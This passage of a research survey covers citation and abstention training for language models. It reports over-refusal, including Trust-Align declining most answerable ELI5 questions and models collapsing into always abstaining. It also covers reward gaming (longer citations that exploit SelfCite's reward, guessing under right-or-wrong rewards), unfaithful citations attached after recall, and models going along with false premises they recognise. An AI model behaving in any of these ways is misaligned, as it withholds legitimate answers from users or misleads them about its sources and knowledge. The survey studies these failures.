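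With only 350 training passages, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3 4B from 49.4 to 59.8 per cent on 299 passages from papers published in 2025. Without this training, GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7 per cent and Gemma 4 31B 72.0 per cent. The task is somewhat easier than finding a source in general, because the team kept only passages from whose wording a search could find the right paper. The reward gives no credit for a different paper that supports the claim equally well, and it does not check whether the originally cited paper supports the claim.

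### Trust-Align: citing and declining together

When the supplied documents hold no answer, a model should decline instead of hunting for something to cite. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, trained models to do both. They require every claim to come from the documents, so answering correctly from memory counts as an error. Their method, Trust-Align, targets five faults:

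- leaving out or getting wrong facts that the documents contain
- answering when the documents do not contain the answer
- declining when they do
- adding redundant citations
- citing passages that do not support the sentence

The team combined questions from ALCE's three data sets with relevant and irrelevant documents, making about 70,000 prompts. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B gave responses with at least one of the faults to about 40,000 of them. The team kept roughly the worse half of these, 19,000 responses, and paired each with a good response, which was a refusal if the question was unanswerable and otherwise an answer GPT-4 assembled from the known facts and their sources. They then trained models on the pairs with DPO.

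Their composite measure, Trust-Score, averages three F1 scores, for deciding when to answer, correctness and citations. They compared Trust-Align with FRONT, the method from *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), which also uses preference pairs but does not target refusals. With Llama 3 8B, Trust-Align scored 69.2 to FRONT's 56.7 on ASQA, 55.0 to 18.9 on QAMPARI, and 44.9 to 27.2 on ELI5. SFT alone reached 66.5, 51.0 and 44.8, so DPO added at most 4.0 points.

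The models over-refuse a good deal, which the composite score does not show. The component scores and the number of questions each model answered imply the following refusal rates for Llama 3 8B.

| Data set | Unanswerable questions declined, FRONT | Unanswerable questions declined, Trust-Align | Answerable questions declined, FRONT | Answerable questions declined, Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
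| ASQA | 2% | 65% | 0% | 32% |
| QAMPARI | 0% | 89% | 0% | 50% |
| ELI5 | 1% | 90% | 0% | 65% |

FRONT almost never declined. Trust-Align declined most unanswerable questions, but also nearly two-thirds of the answerable ones on ELI5. Its ELI5 score still rose, partly because 79 per cent of the test questions were unanswerable. Some of its refusals of answerable questions may be reasonable, since Song and colleagues call a question answerable if the documents support even one fact in the reference answer. But a Trust-Align model was similarly cautious in Thakur and colleagues' *Minecraft* test.

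Training on refusals did help with citations. When the team removed the unanswerable questions from the training data, Llama 3 8B answered every question on ASQA, and its citation F1 fell from 88.3 to 81.4. A likely reason is that the model was again citing passages that did not contain its answers.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

A model can satisfy all these rewards by recalling an answer from training and then finding a passage to attach to it. The citation would be correct, because the passage supports the claim, but not faithful, because the model did not rely on the passage. The same objection applied to GopherCite, because it wrote its answer before choosing a quotation.

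A reader who opens the source and checks the claim loses little if the citation is unfaithful. But it is risky to treat a citation as evidence of how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might recall a drug interaction from memory and cite a leaflet that happens to agree. If the leaflet is later corrected, the model may still give the old answer.

Gao and colleagues showed that unfaithful citations can pass an entailment check. They had ChatGPT answer questions without any documents, then cited the most similar retrieved passage for each sentence, so the passages could not have influenced the answers. TRUE still classified 26.7 per cent of sentences as supported on ASQA and 15.5 per cent on ELI5, compared with 73.6 and 51.1 per cent when ChatGPT had the passages in its prompt. Huang and colleagues found that when no passage was relevant, their trained model sometimes answered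 from memory and cited irrelevant passages anyway.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B to see what makes it add a citation. They asked each question twice, once with a document that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated document of the same form. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other and measured the effect on its preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence.

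Copying the state at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The model seems to mark a name in the question when the same name appears in the document, and this mark seems to affect, through later parts of the network, whether the model cites. The state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. The researchers could also restore over 90 per cent of missing citations by amplifying the components involved, with almost no effect on the answers, which suggests that citing and answering are at least partly separate processes.

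This suggests unfaithful citation but does not prove it. van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not measure how far the two processes overlap. They studied one fairly small model with very short documents. The unrelated documents were also about other subjects, so the model could tell the two cases apart just by matching names. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have better tested whether the model checks more than names.

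*C2-Cite*, by Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), is designed to tie citations more closely to their documents. A model normally treats a citation number as an arbitrary symbol. C2-Cite instead averages the numerical representations of the words in a document and uses the result to represent its citation number. To cite, the model picks the document whose average best matches its current internal state. Training also makes the model pay more attention to earlier citations as it continues writing.

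Yu and colleagues report that their method improves on FRONT by an average of 5.8 per cent in citation F1 and 17.4 per cent in correctness. The design should help most when a model reads the right passage but cites the wrong number. That may be a minor problem. Huang and colleagues' percentages imply 19 citation errors, of which only 1 was of this kind and 12 came from misreading a passage. A close match between a sentence and a document also doesn't show that the sentence came from that document.

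SelfCite tests reliance more directly. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by removing the cited sentences from the document and then by removing everything else. If C is the full document, E the cited sentences and r the model's statement, the two parts of the reward are

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if the model needs the cited sentences to make the statement. The hold is high if they are enough on their own. Adding the two cancels the term for the full document and leaves

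reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the model gives the statement a probability of 0.3 given only the cited sentences and 0.02 without them. The reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio, 15, which is about 2.7. If the model knows the fact from training and gives the statement a probability of 0.4 either way, the reward is zero, however well the cited sentences support it. An entailment checker would give the highest score in both cases.

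The team started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that others had fine-tuned to cite sources. For each statement, the team sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. It then trained the model to prefer that citation to the original, using 2,000 questions and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs less memory. Average citation F1 across five data sets rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the trained model also picked the best of ten citations. The correctness of its answers barely changed.

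A model can also exploit this reward without citing better text. The best-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer, and a model trained on them directly learned to cite more text. Its precision on HotpotQA fell from 77.9 to 62.9 per cent. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the rejected answers, so that length no longer distinguished good citations from bad ones. Precision then rose to 82.3 per cent.

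SelfCite's test addresses the objection better than an entailment check because it measures whether the text affects what the model writes. But the method only ranks the candidate citations for each statement and sets no minimum reward. When the model recalls a fact from training, all the candidates may score close to zero, and the method still picks the highest-scoring one as the citation. The test can also miss passages the model relied on. If two passages state the same fact, removing one changes little because the model can use the other.

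After training, the model writes citations without running the test, so their faithfulness depends on how well it has learned to predict the result. Chuang and colleagues did not measure this. Their F1 scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences support each statement, which again measure correctness. A direct test of faithfulness would be to change a fact in the cited passage, such as the name of Uganda's capital, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

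## 2025 to 2026: Rewards that make abstaining worthwhile

A citation reward can go wrong because its checker makes mistakes, but a reward for correct answers has a flaw even with a perfect checker, because "I don't know" never matches the answer key. Schulman had recommended reinforcement learning because a model that guesses will mostly be wrong and score badly. But this discourages guessing only if a wrong answer scores worse than no answer. In the reinforcement learning that developers now use to improve reasoning, the two usually score the same.

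### What right-or-wrong rewards do to abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect with maths problems that have no solution. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems so that they still looked normal but lacked essential information. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, the rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version leaves out where the list starts, so the answer could be 7, if the list runs from 1 to 69, or 37, if it runs from 27 to 44. A model with ordinary training assumed without justification that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

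The team trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on solvable problems, using PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct abstained on 30 per cent before training and 8 per cent after. After training, none of the four models abstained on more than 16 per cent of the questions in any of three unanswerable test sets.

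The researchers then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with altered ones and gave 1 point for abstaining on those. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Altered maths problems: solvable training only | Altered maths problems: 10% altered | Factual questions: solvable training only | Factual questions: 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
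| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 73 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2 | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 75 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0 | 1 | 16 | 35 |

After the change, three models' scores on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, did not fall, and Llama's fell by 3 points. On 40 harder contest problems, scores fell by 3 to 10 points. The smallest model learned to abstain on most unanswerable questions only once altered problems made up 30 per cent of its training mix.

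Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, even outside mathematics. The factual test cannot show this because, like the refusal tests in *R-Tuning*, it contains only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score.

The damage from ordinary training is better established. Kirichenko and colleagues compared 20 models on AbstentionBench and found that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average, including in maths and science, the subjects such training targets. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. The controlled experiment matters because comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of other differences between them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that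 reasoning models often have internal signals that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. If so, training may have reduced models' tendency to abstain more than their ability to recognise unsolvable problems.

### When guessing pays

The thresholds given earlier assumed that abstaining earns nothing. Suppose instead that it earns r points, while a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs c. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is more than r only when

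p > (r + c) ÷ (1 + c)

If c and r are both zero, the threshold is zero, and any guess that could be right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The next table gives the threshold for several reward schemes.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
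| 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 65% |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |

The second row is the kind of scheme under which Kang and colleagues' model kept guessing, because errors and abstentions carried the same penalty.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) argues that tests create the same incentive. One of its examples is a question about Adam Kalai's birthday. A model that doesn't know the date has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it correctly. If the test marks answers only right or wrong, guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know", which scores zero. Developers who choose models by such scores will therefore favour the ones that guess.

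Kalai and his co-authors propose stating a confidence target t in the test instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while abstaining scores zero. With this penalty, the formula gives a threshold of exactly t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.2. The birthday guess now loses almost 3 points on average.

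The formula says when a model should abstain, but the model still has to learn how its own chances vary from question to question.

### How the reward reaches the model

Most later experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that trained ATTRICITE to find citations. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

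Suppose a model writes eight responses, of which seven are wrong and one is "I don't know". If wrong answers and abstentions both score −1, all eight rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If abstaining scores 0 instead, the average reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The abstention's advantage is then 0.875 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.125 ÷ 0.33, or about −0.38. The single abstention therefore pushes the model firmly towards abstaining on that question.

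The table gives the advantages for this group and two others when a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention 0.

| Group of eight | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | The abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | – | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 1 correct, 6 wrong, 1 abstention | +2.33 | −0.54 | +0.90 |
| 5 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.73 | −1.60 | −0.44 |

The abstention's advantage turns negative once correct answers outnumber wrong ones, which is the same 50 per cent threshold. Unlike R-Tuning, this method doesn't require the developer to label questions "known" or "unknown", because each group of attempts gives a new estimate of how often the model answers correctly.

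### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with this three-way reward on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and used another language model to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of CRAG questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right, got wrong or declined, with and without retrieved documents.

| Training | With documents: right | Wrong | Declined | Without documents: right | Wrong | Declined |
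|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention here too. Compared with it, the three-way reward prevented 20 wrong answers per 100 questions with documents and 41 without them, while losing about 4 right answers in each case. CRaFT had a much worse tradeoff on MMLU, losing nearly 11 right answers to prevent 12 errors.

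The model also abstained sensibly on school maths problems, which it had not trained on. It declined 2.7 per cent of them and got 84.6 per cent right. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3 per cent.

Transfer was weaker on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. The TruthRL version of Llama gave 0.9 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions with documents, and 7.7 more without them. In both cases, declining every question would have scored higher on the measure used to train it.

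Wei and colleagues also tried a bonus for abstaining on questions that the original model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. This lowered the margin of right over wrong answers from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the fixed labels, which went out of date during training. Zhu and colleagues had found the same problem in supervised fine-tuning.

They then varied the reward for abstaining. The last two columns of the table subtract 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer.

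| Abstention reward | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They concluded that a reward of zero for abstaining works best. That is true if an error is as bad as a right answer is good, which is also the assumption built into the reward. For a user who considers an error three times as bad, a reward of 0.5 works better, and the model trained with a reward of zero is slightly worse than one that never answers.

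### TIAR

In the three-way scheme, every abstention earns zero, whether the question was hopeless or easy. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust for this by adding a term to the abstention's advantage after GRPO has calculated it:

new advantage = old advantage + (1 − 2p)

Here p is the share of the group's attempted answers that were correct. If all seven attempts are wrong, p is 0 and the abstention's advantage rises from 2.65 to 3.65. If five of seven are correct, the advantage falls from −0.44 to −0.87. Changing the reward instead of the advantage would have shifted the group's average and weakened the signal from rare correct answers to hard questions. In a test, changing the reward lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

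The added term also changes sign at 50 per cent, so TIAR pushes harder in each direction without moving the threshold. The gains over TruthRL were correspondingly small. On the false-premise questions of (QA)2, TIAR's abstention F1 was 58.2 with Llama 3.1 8B and 79.7 with Qwen3 8B, compared with 58.0 and 79.1 for TruthRL. R-Tuning scored 79.9 with Qwen. The Llama model trained with TIAR still missed more than half of the false premises. TIAR also lowered accuracy on this data set by 2 to 3 points.

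Pan and colleagues report that TIAR has a better F1 than TruthRL on 17 of the 31 parts of AbstentionBench, but if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least as favourable to TIAR more than a third of the time. Each result comes from one training run. Halving the added term raised Llama's false-premise score to 61.4, so this setting mattered more than the choice between TIAR and TruthRL.

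### When the reward goes too far

The same reward can work very differently on two small models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two such models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong answer scored −1, and the team varied the reward for abstaining.

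| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen3 4B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

The thresholds explain much of the difference. Before training, Granite got about 45 per cent of the questions right and Qwen about 65 per cent. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones should answer everything if its overall accuracy is above the threshold and nothing if it is below. Granite behaved almost like that. Qwen declined more selectively, losing about 12 right answers and avoiding 23 wrong ones as the reward rose from −0.25 to 0.3. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table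 mean little.

A model can also collapse into always abstaining when another policy would earn more reward. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3 1.7B a reward of 1 for solving a maths problem, 0.4 for abstaining and 0 for an error. Trained with a standard algorithm similar to GRPO, the model learned to abstain every time, which earns 0.4 per problem. Trained with a different objective, it solved 21 per cent of the problems and abstained on 58 per cent, which earns an average of 0.44.

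The standard algorithm got stuck because it learns only from differences between responses in a group. If a model abstains 98 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of its groups of eight responses contain only abstentions, and the model learns nothing from them. The more often it abstains, the less training pushes it to start answering again.

Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with

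(1 − v) × log P(right) + v × log(1 − P(wrong))

where v is the value of abstaining, from 0 to 1. As the chance of a right answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the pressure to solve the problem never disappears. The threshold is still v, because a model that maximises this quantity will always attempt a problem it has at least a v chance of solving. Below the threshold, however, it will still attempt the problem some of the time. If v is 0.8 and it has a 10 per cent chance of success, it will try on about 22 per cent of occasions.

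They trained one model on several values of v and set its level of caution with a phrase in the prompt. On problems from AIME, a difficult school maths competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model's output often included a reason for its decision, such as a mistake found in the derivation. On AbstentionBench, which covers many other subjects, the same setting had an average F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.59 for the developer's own instruction-tuned model of the same size.

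The opposite failure, which Goldberg had predicted, is that a model never learns to abstain. On open-ended maths problems, Granite initially said "I don't know" 0.03 per cent of the time, so only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention to reward. After reinforcement learning, it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first fine-tuning it on medical questions, some of which had "I don't know" as the answer. Choosing those questions at random worked slightly better than choosing the ones the model had got wrong. This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, who found that randomly assigned abstentions do not teach a model when to abstain. But abstentions made up only about 30 per cent of the random set, against about 60 per cent of the other, and the test was small, so the comparison is uncertain.

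### Saying what is missing

"I don't know" is a poor response to a problem with a missing number, because the user could probably supply that number. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for identifying the missing information. One of their problems gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y.

On an unsolvable problem, the model received 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judged that its explanation matched a reference. It received 0 for giving an answer. On a solvable problem, it received 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and -1 for abstaining.

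Suppose the model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem if it is solvable. Abstaining with the right explanation then has a higher expected reward than answering if the model is more than 60 per cent sure that the problem is defective. Without the right explanation, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. The bonus therefore favours specific explanations over vague caution, which trains the model to detect defective problems. It doesn't train the model to admit that a sound problem is too hard, because abstaining on such a problem loses points and guessing can't.

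The table gives percentages on a test built largely from AbstentionBench.

| Model | Unsolvable: abstained | Unsolvable: named the gap | Solvable: right | Solvable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 9.4 | 0.6 | 48.8 | 18.8 |
| After SFT only | 51.9 | 37.0 | 55.4 | 17.3 |
| Full training, no unsolvable problems | 4.4 | 3.1 | 67.5 | 0.5 |
| Full training, no bonus for explaining | 64.5 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 17.2 |
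| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2 | 46.5 | 78.6 | 8.5 |

The small model identified what was missing more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. Most of that ability came from SFT and the unsolvable problems, while the bonus added 5 points.

Liang and colleagues say that the training preserves performance on solvable problems, which is true relative to the original model. But when the same training left out unsolvable problems, the share of right answers was 10 points higher and the model almost never abstained needlessly. The penalty for abstaining on solvable problems limited needless abstentions, which rose to 36.2 per cent of those problems without it.

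### Asking, answering conditionally or abstaining

As an illustration, suppose a user asks how long a train takes to travel 300 kilometres but doesn't give its speed. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank the possible responses to such a question and reward them accordingly.

| Response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing fact | "How fast is the train?" | 1.0 |
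| Answer conditionally | "300 ÷ v hours, if v is its speed in km/h" | 0.6 |
| Abstain | "The question doesn't give enough information." | 0.3 |
| State an assumption and answer | "Assuming 100 km/h, 3 hours" | −0.3 |
| Invent the fact silently | "3 hours" | −1.0 |

The team created 120,000 training problems by removing or blurring a condition needed for the solution, and mixed them with solvable problems so that about 30 per cent had a missing or unclear condition. Models trained with their method, ACA-RL, quickly learn to abstain. As training continues, they replace some abstentions with questions or conditional answers.

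On 274 human-checked problems, Qwen3 8B scored 51.7 with ACA-RL, 48.7 after training that rewarded only "I don't know", and 8.7 after training on solvable problems alone. Qwen3 14B scored 57.2, 49.4 and 5.3 respectively. ACA-RL lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 2 to 4 points. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours ACA-RL over a method that rewards only abstention, because GPT-5 assigned the scores using the same categories as the reward.

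One of their results complicates the case against right-or-wrong rewards. Training on solvable problems cut Qwen3 8B's behaviour score on a set of unanswerable word problems from 33.5 to 8.8, but a separate measure of plain abstention rose slightly, from 72.6 to 74.1 per cent. The two measures capture different things, so the apparent damage depends on which one a researcher uses.

The ranking is also debatable, because a fixed order of rewards can't reflect that a clarifying question is more useful in some cases than in others. In the earlier example of a dog's prednisone dose, a formula based on the dog's weight answers the question at once, while asking for the weight makes the owner write again. Asking is more useful when the calculation is complicated or the missing fact changes which method applies.

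### A separate selector does better

These methods all train the model that writes the answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared that approach with leaving the model unchanged and training a second component to decide whether to show its answer, much as GopherCite's reward model did.

The experiments used Qwen3 14B and closed-book questions from TriviaQA. For a confidence threshold t, a correct answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer −t, and an abstention 0. This is Kalai et al.'s scoring rule with every score multiplied by 1 − t. The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used during reinforcement learning.

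The basic filter used the probability that the original model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was true. The team adjusted this probability to match the model's actual accuracy, using 500 other questions. The learned selector was a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters, trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict which were correct. The team also trained the answering model with four versions of reinforcement learning, which differed in the size of the groups, whether the model trained on each question at one threshold or three, and whether the penalty followed the stated threshold.

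| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: score | NaturalQuestions: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, four versions | 27.5 to 46.3% | 22.1 to 31.0% | −0.027 to 0.009 | −0.077 to −0.023 |
| Adjusted confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
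| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector let the system answer more questions with fewer errors, and it beat the filter in all three training runs. Most of the extra coverage came at the 0.85 threshold, where the filter showed answers to only 2 of 2,000 questions. At 0.65, the two had similar coverage, but the selector had an error rate of 16.2 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent for the filter. On NaturalQuestions, which neither was trained on, both did worse than a system that never answers.

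None of the changes to reinforcement learning brought a consistent gain. Making the penalty follow the threshold raised the score by 0.036 on average, but it helped in two runs and hurt in the third. Terven and colleagues point out that when all eight responses in a group attempt an answer, raising the threshold lowers every score by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. The higher penalty therefore affects training only in groups that also contain an abstention.

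### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict with TruthRL comes from the choice of baseline. In both studies, reinforcement learning greatly improved on the original model. In Terven and colleagues' table, it raised the TriviaQA score by 0.11 to 0.15. In an earlier phase of their work, models trained with a penalty for errors also beat models trained on right-or-wrong rewards in all six comparisons. But in Terven and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning did not beat a simple confidence filter, a baseline that Wei and colleagues did not test.

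The choice of metric also matters. TruthRL's main measure subtracts as much for an error as it adds for a right answer, while thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 make the penalty about 1.9 and 5.7 times the reward. Under these stricter thresholds, the TruthRL model that got 56.6 per cent right and 19.4 per cent wrong would average −0.004, almost exactly the score for never answering. The untrained model would average −0.20. The comparison is a little unfair to TruthRL, which was not trained for the higher thresholds, but the same model could count as a success by one study's metric and as no better than a model that never answers by the other's.

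The tasks and training setups also gave the models different opportunities to improve. TruthRL's largest gains in correct answers came with documents, where a model can improve by reading more carefully, whereas a closed-book model either recalls the fact or doesn't. Terven and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning and limited training responses to 32 tokens, so their model could not reason at length about whether it was likely to be right, as the maths models of Arora and colleagues did before abstaining.

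Differences in scale and grading make it harder to draw further conclusions. The twelve reinforcement learning runs took about two hours each and used 504 questions, while the selector learned from 2,000. TruthRL used a language model to grade answers, while the selector study used exact matches with a list. A reviewer checked 150 of that study's responses and found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong. Correcting these errors barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA, but the same kind of error would also have affected training. No study has yet compared a selector with TruthRL or the method of Arora and colleagues on the same model, questions and penalty.

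Every question in that study had an answer, so the selector learned to separate right answers from wrong ones. Wagner's results suggest that this ability may not extend to questions with no answer. A selector also can't ask for the train's speed or point out that y is undefined, because it can only withhold what the model wrote.

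## 2026: How current models handle what they cannot answer

In most of the experiments on abstention rewards, researchers controlled the training and could compare its effects. The training of commercial models is largely secret, so outsiders have to judge these models by their behaviour in tests. Developers publish some of those tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

### Asking about a premise, then assuming it

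Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test that presents each false premise to the model in two ways. One is a direct question, such as "Did Karlyn Kohrs Campbell develop a framework called feminist resonance?" The other is a question that assumes the framework exists, such as how it extends traditional rhetorical criticism. Campbell is a real scholar of rhetoric, but the framework is invented. Other questions refer to invented scientific ideas, including a "Martinez-Singh hypothesis" about atolls.

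Anthropic counts the model as dishonest only if it rejects the premise when asked directly but goes along with it when the other question assumes it. A model that accepts the premise both times is wrong but consistent, so it does not count as dishonest. This is meant to separate a model that can't recognize a false premise from one that can but doesn't point it out. GPT-3 failed in the second way when it answered questions about tigers' eggs.

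"Dishonest" may be too strong a word for a model that goes along with a question that assumes the framework exists, because the model may never have considered whether it does. Anthropic uses a direct question because it prompts the model to consider this.

The measure also has to be interpreted in light of what the model knows. Suppose a well-informed model recognises 90 of 100 false premises when asked about them directly, but accepts 9 of those 90 when they are embedded in a question. A poorly informed model recognises only 20 and accepts 4 of them when embedded. If both models also accept every premise they don't recognise as false, the well-informed model is dishonest on more questions (9 versus 4) but accepts far fewer false premises overall (19 versus 84).

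Opus 4.5 had the lowest dishonesty rate of the Claude models in the comparison, and Anthropic considered the test nearly saturated, meaning almost too easy to reveal further progress. When the model rejected a premise, it typically said the idea might be real but very obscure, might be newer than its training data, or might be made up. Offering several explanations is sensible for an unknown framework, but it would be a poor response to the question about Einstein's Nobel Prize, where the model should know what is wrong.

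Results for later models are harder to follow. A LessWrong post, *is claude mythos the most dishonest or does the system card*, pointed out a confusing chart in Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The caption gave the new model the highest "dishonesty rate", at 80.0 per cent, although the chart's title and context suggested that it showed honesty. This was the first problem Claude Opus 4.6 found when the post's author asked it to check the card's charts. *Overview*, a summary of the card, treats 80 per cent as the rate at which the model pushed back against false premises, which is much more plausible. Since Opus 4.5 had scored close to the maximum on the earlier test, a best score of 80 per cent probably means that Anthropic had made the test harder or changed the measure.

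By September 2026, the test no longer appeared in the honesty section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. That section covers factual questions, honesty under pressure, bias towards the model's own work and copying answers.

According to *GPT 5.5*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI tests for hallucinations on conversations that users had flagged. These conversations are more realistic than questions about invented frameworks, but users can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who believes that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity has no reason to complain when a model agrees, so this method will tend to miss cases where the model accepts a user's false premise.

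### AA-Omniscience: knowledge and guessing

The company Artificial Analysis tests models from many developers on the same questions. Its AA-Omniscience test, which Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The model answers from memory, and each response counts as right, wrong or declined. The main score is

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

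A declined question scores zero. This is the same scheme as TruthRL's three-way reward, with the same 50 per cent threshold for answering.

The results also include a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + declined)

The rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly. The denominator excludes correct answers because the rate is meant to show what a model does when it doesn't have the answer. If the denominator included all questions, a model could lower its rate just by learning more facts, even if it still guessed whenever it didn't know the answer.

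Three imaginary models show how the measures can disagree.

| Imaginary model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate | Errors among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, usually guesses | 70 | 24 | 6 | 46 | 80% | 26% |
| Knows a little, usually declines | 10 | 4 | 86 | 6 | 4% | 29% |
| Knows a lot, declines selectively | 60 | 8 | 32 | 52 | 20% | 12% |

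The model that knows little has by far the best hallucination rate, yet the few answers it gives are the least reliable of all.

In an earlier set of results, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 per cent. This means it declined 99 per cent of the questions it did not get right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the time, answering 67 per cent of all questions correctly.

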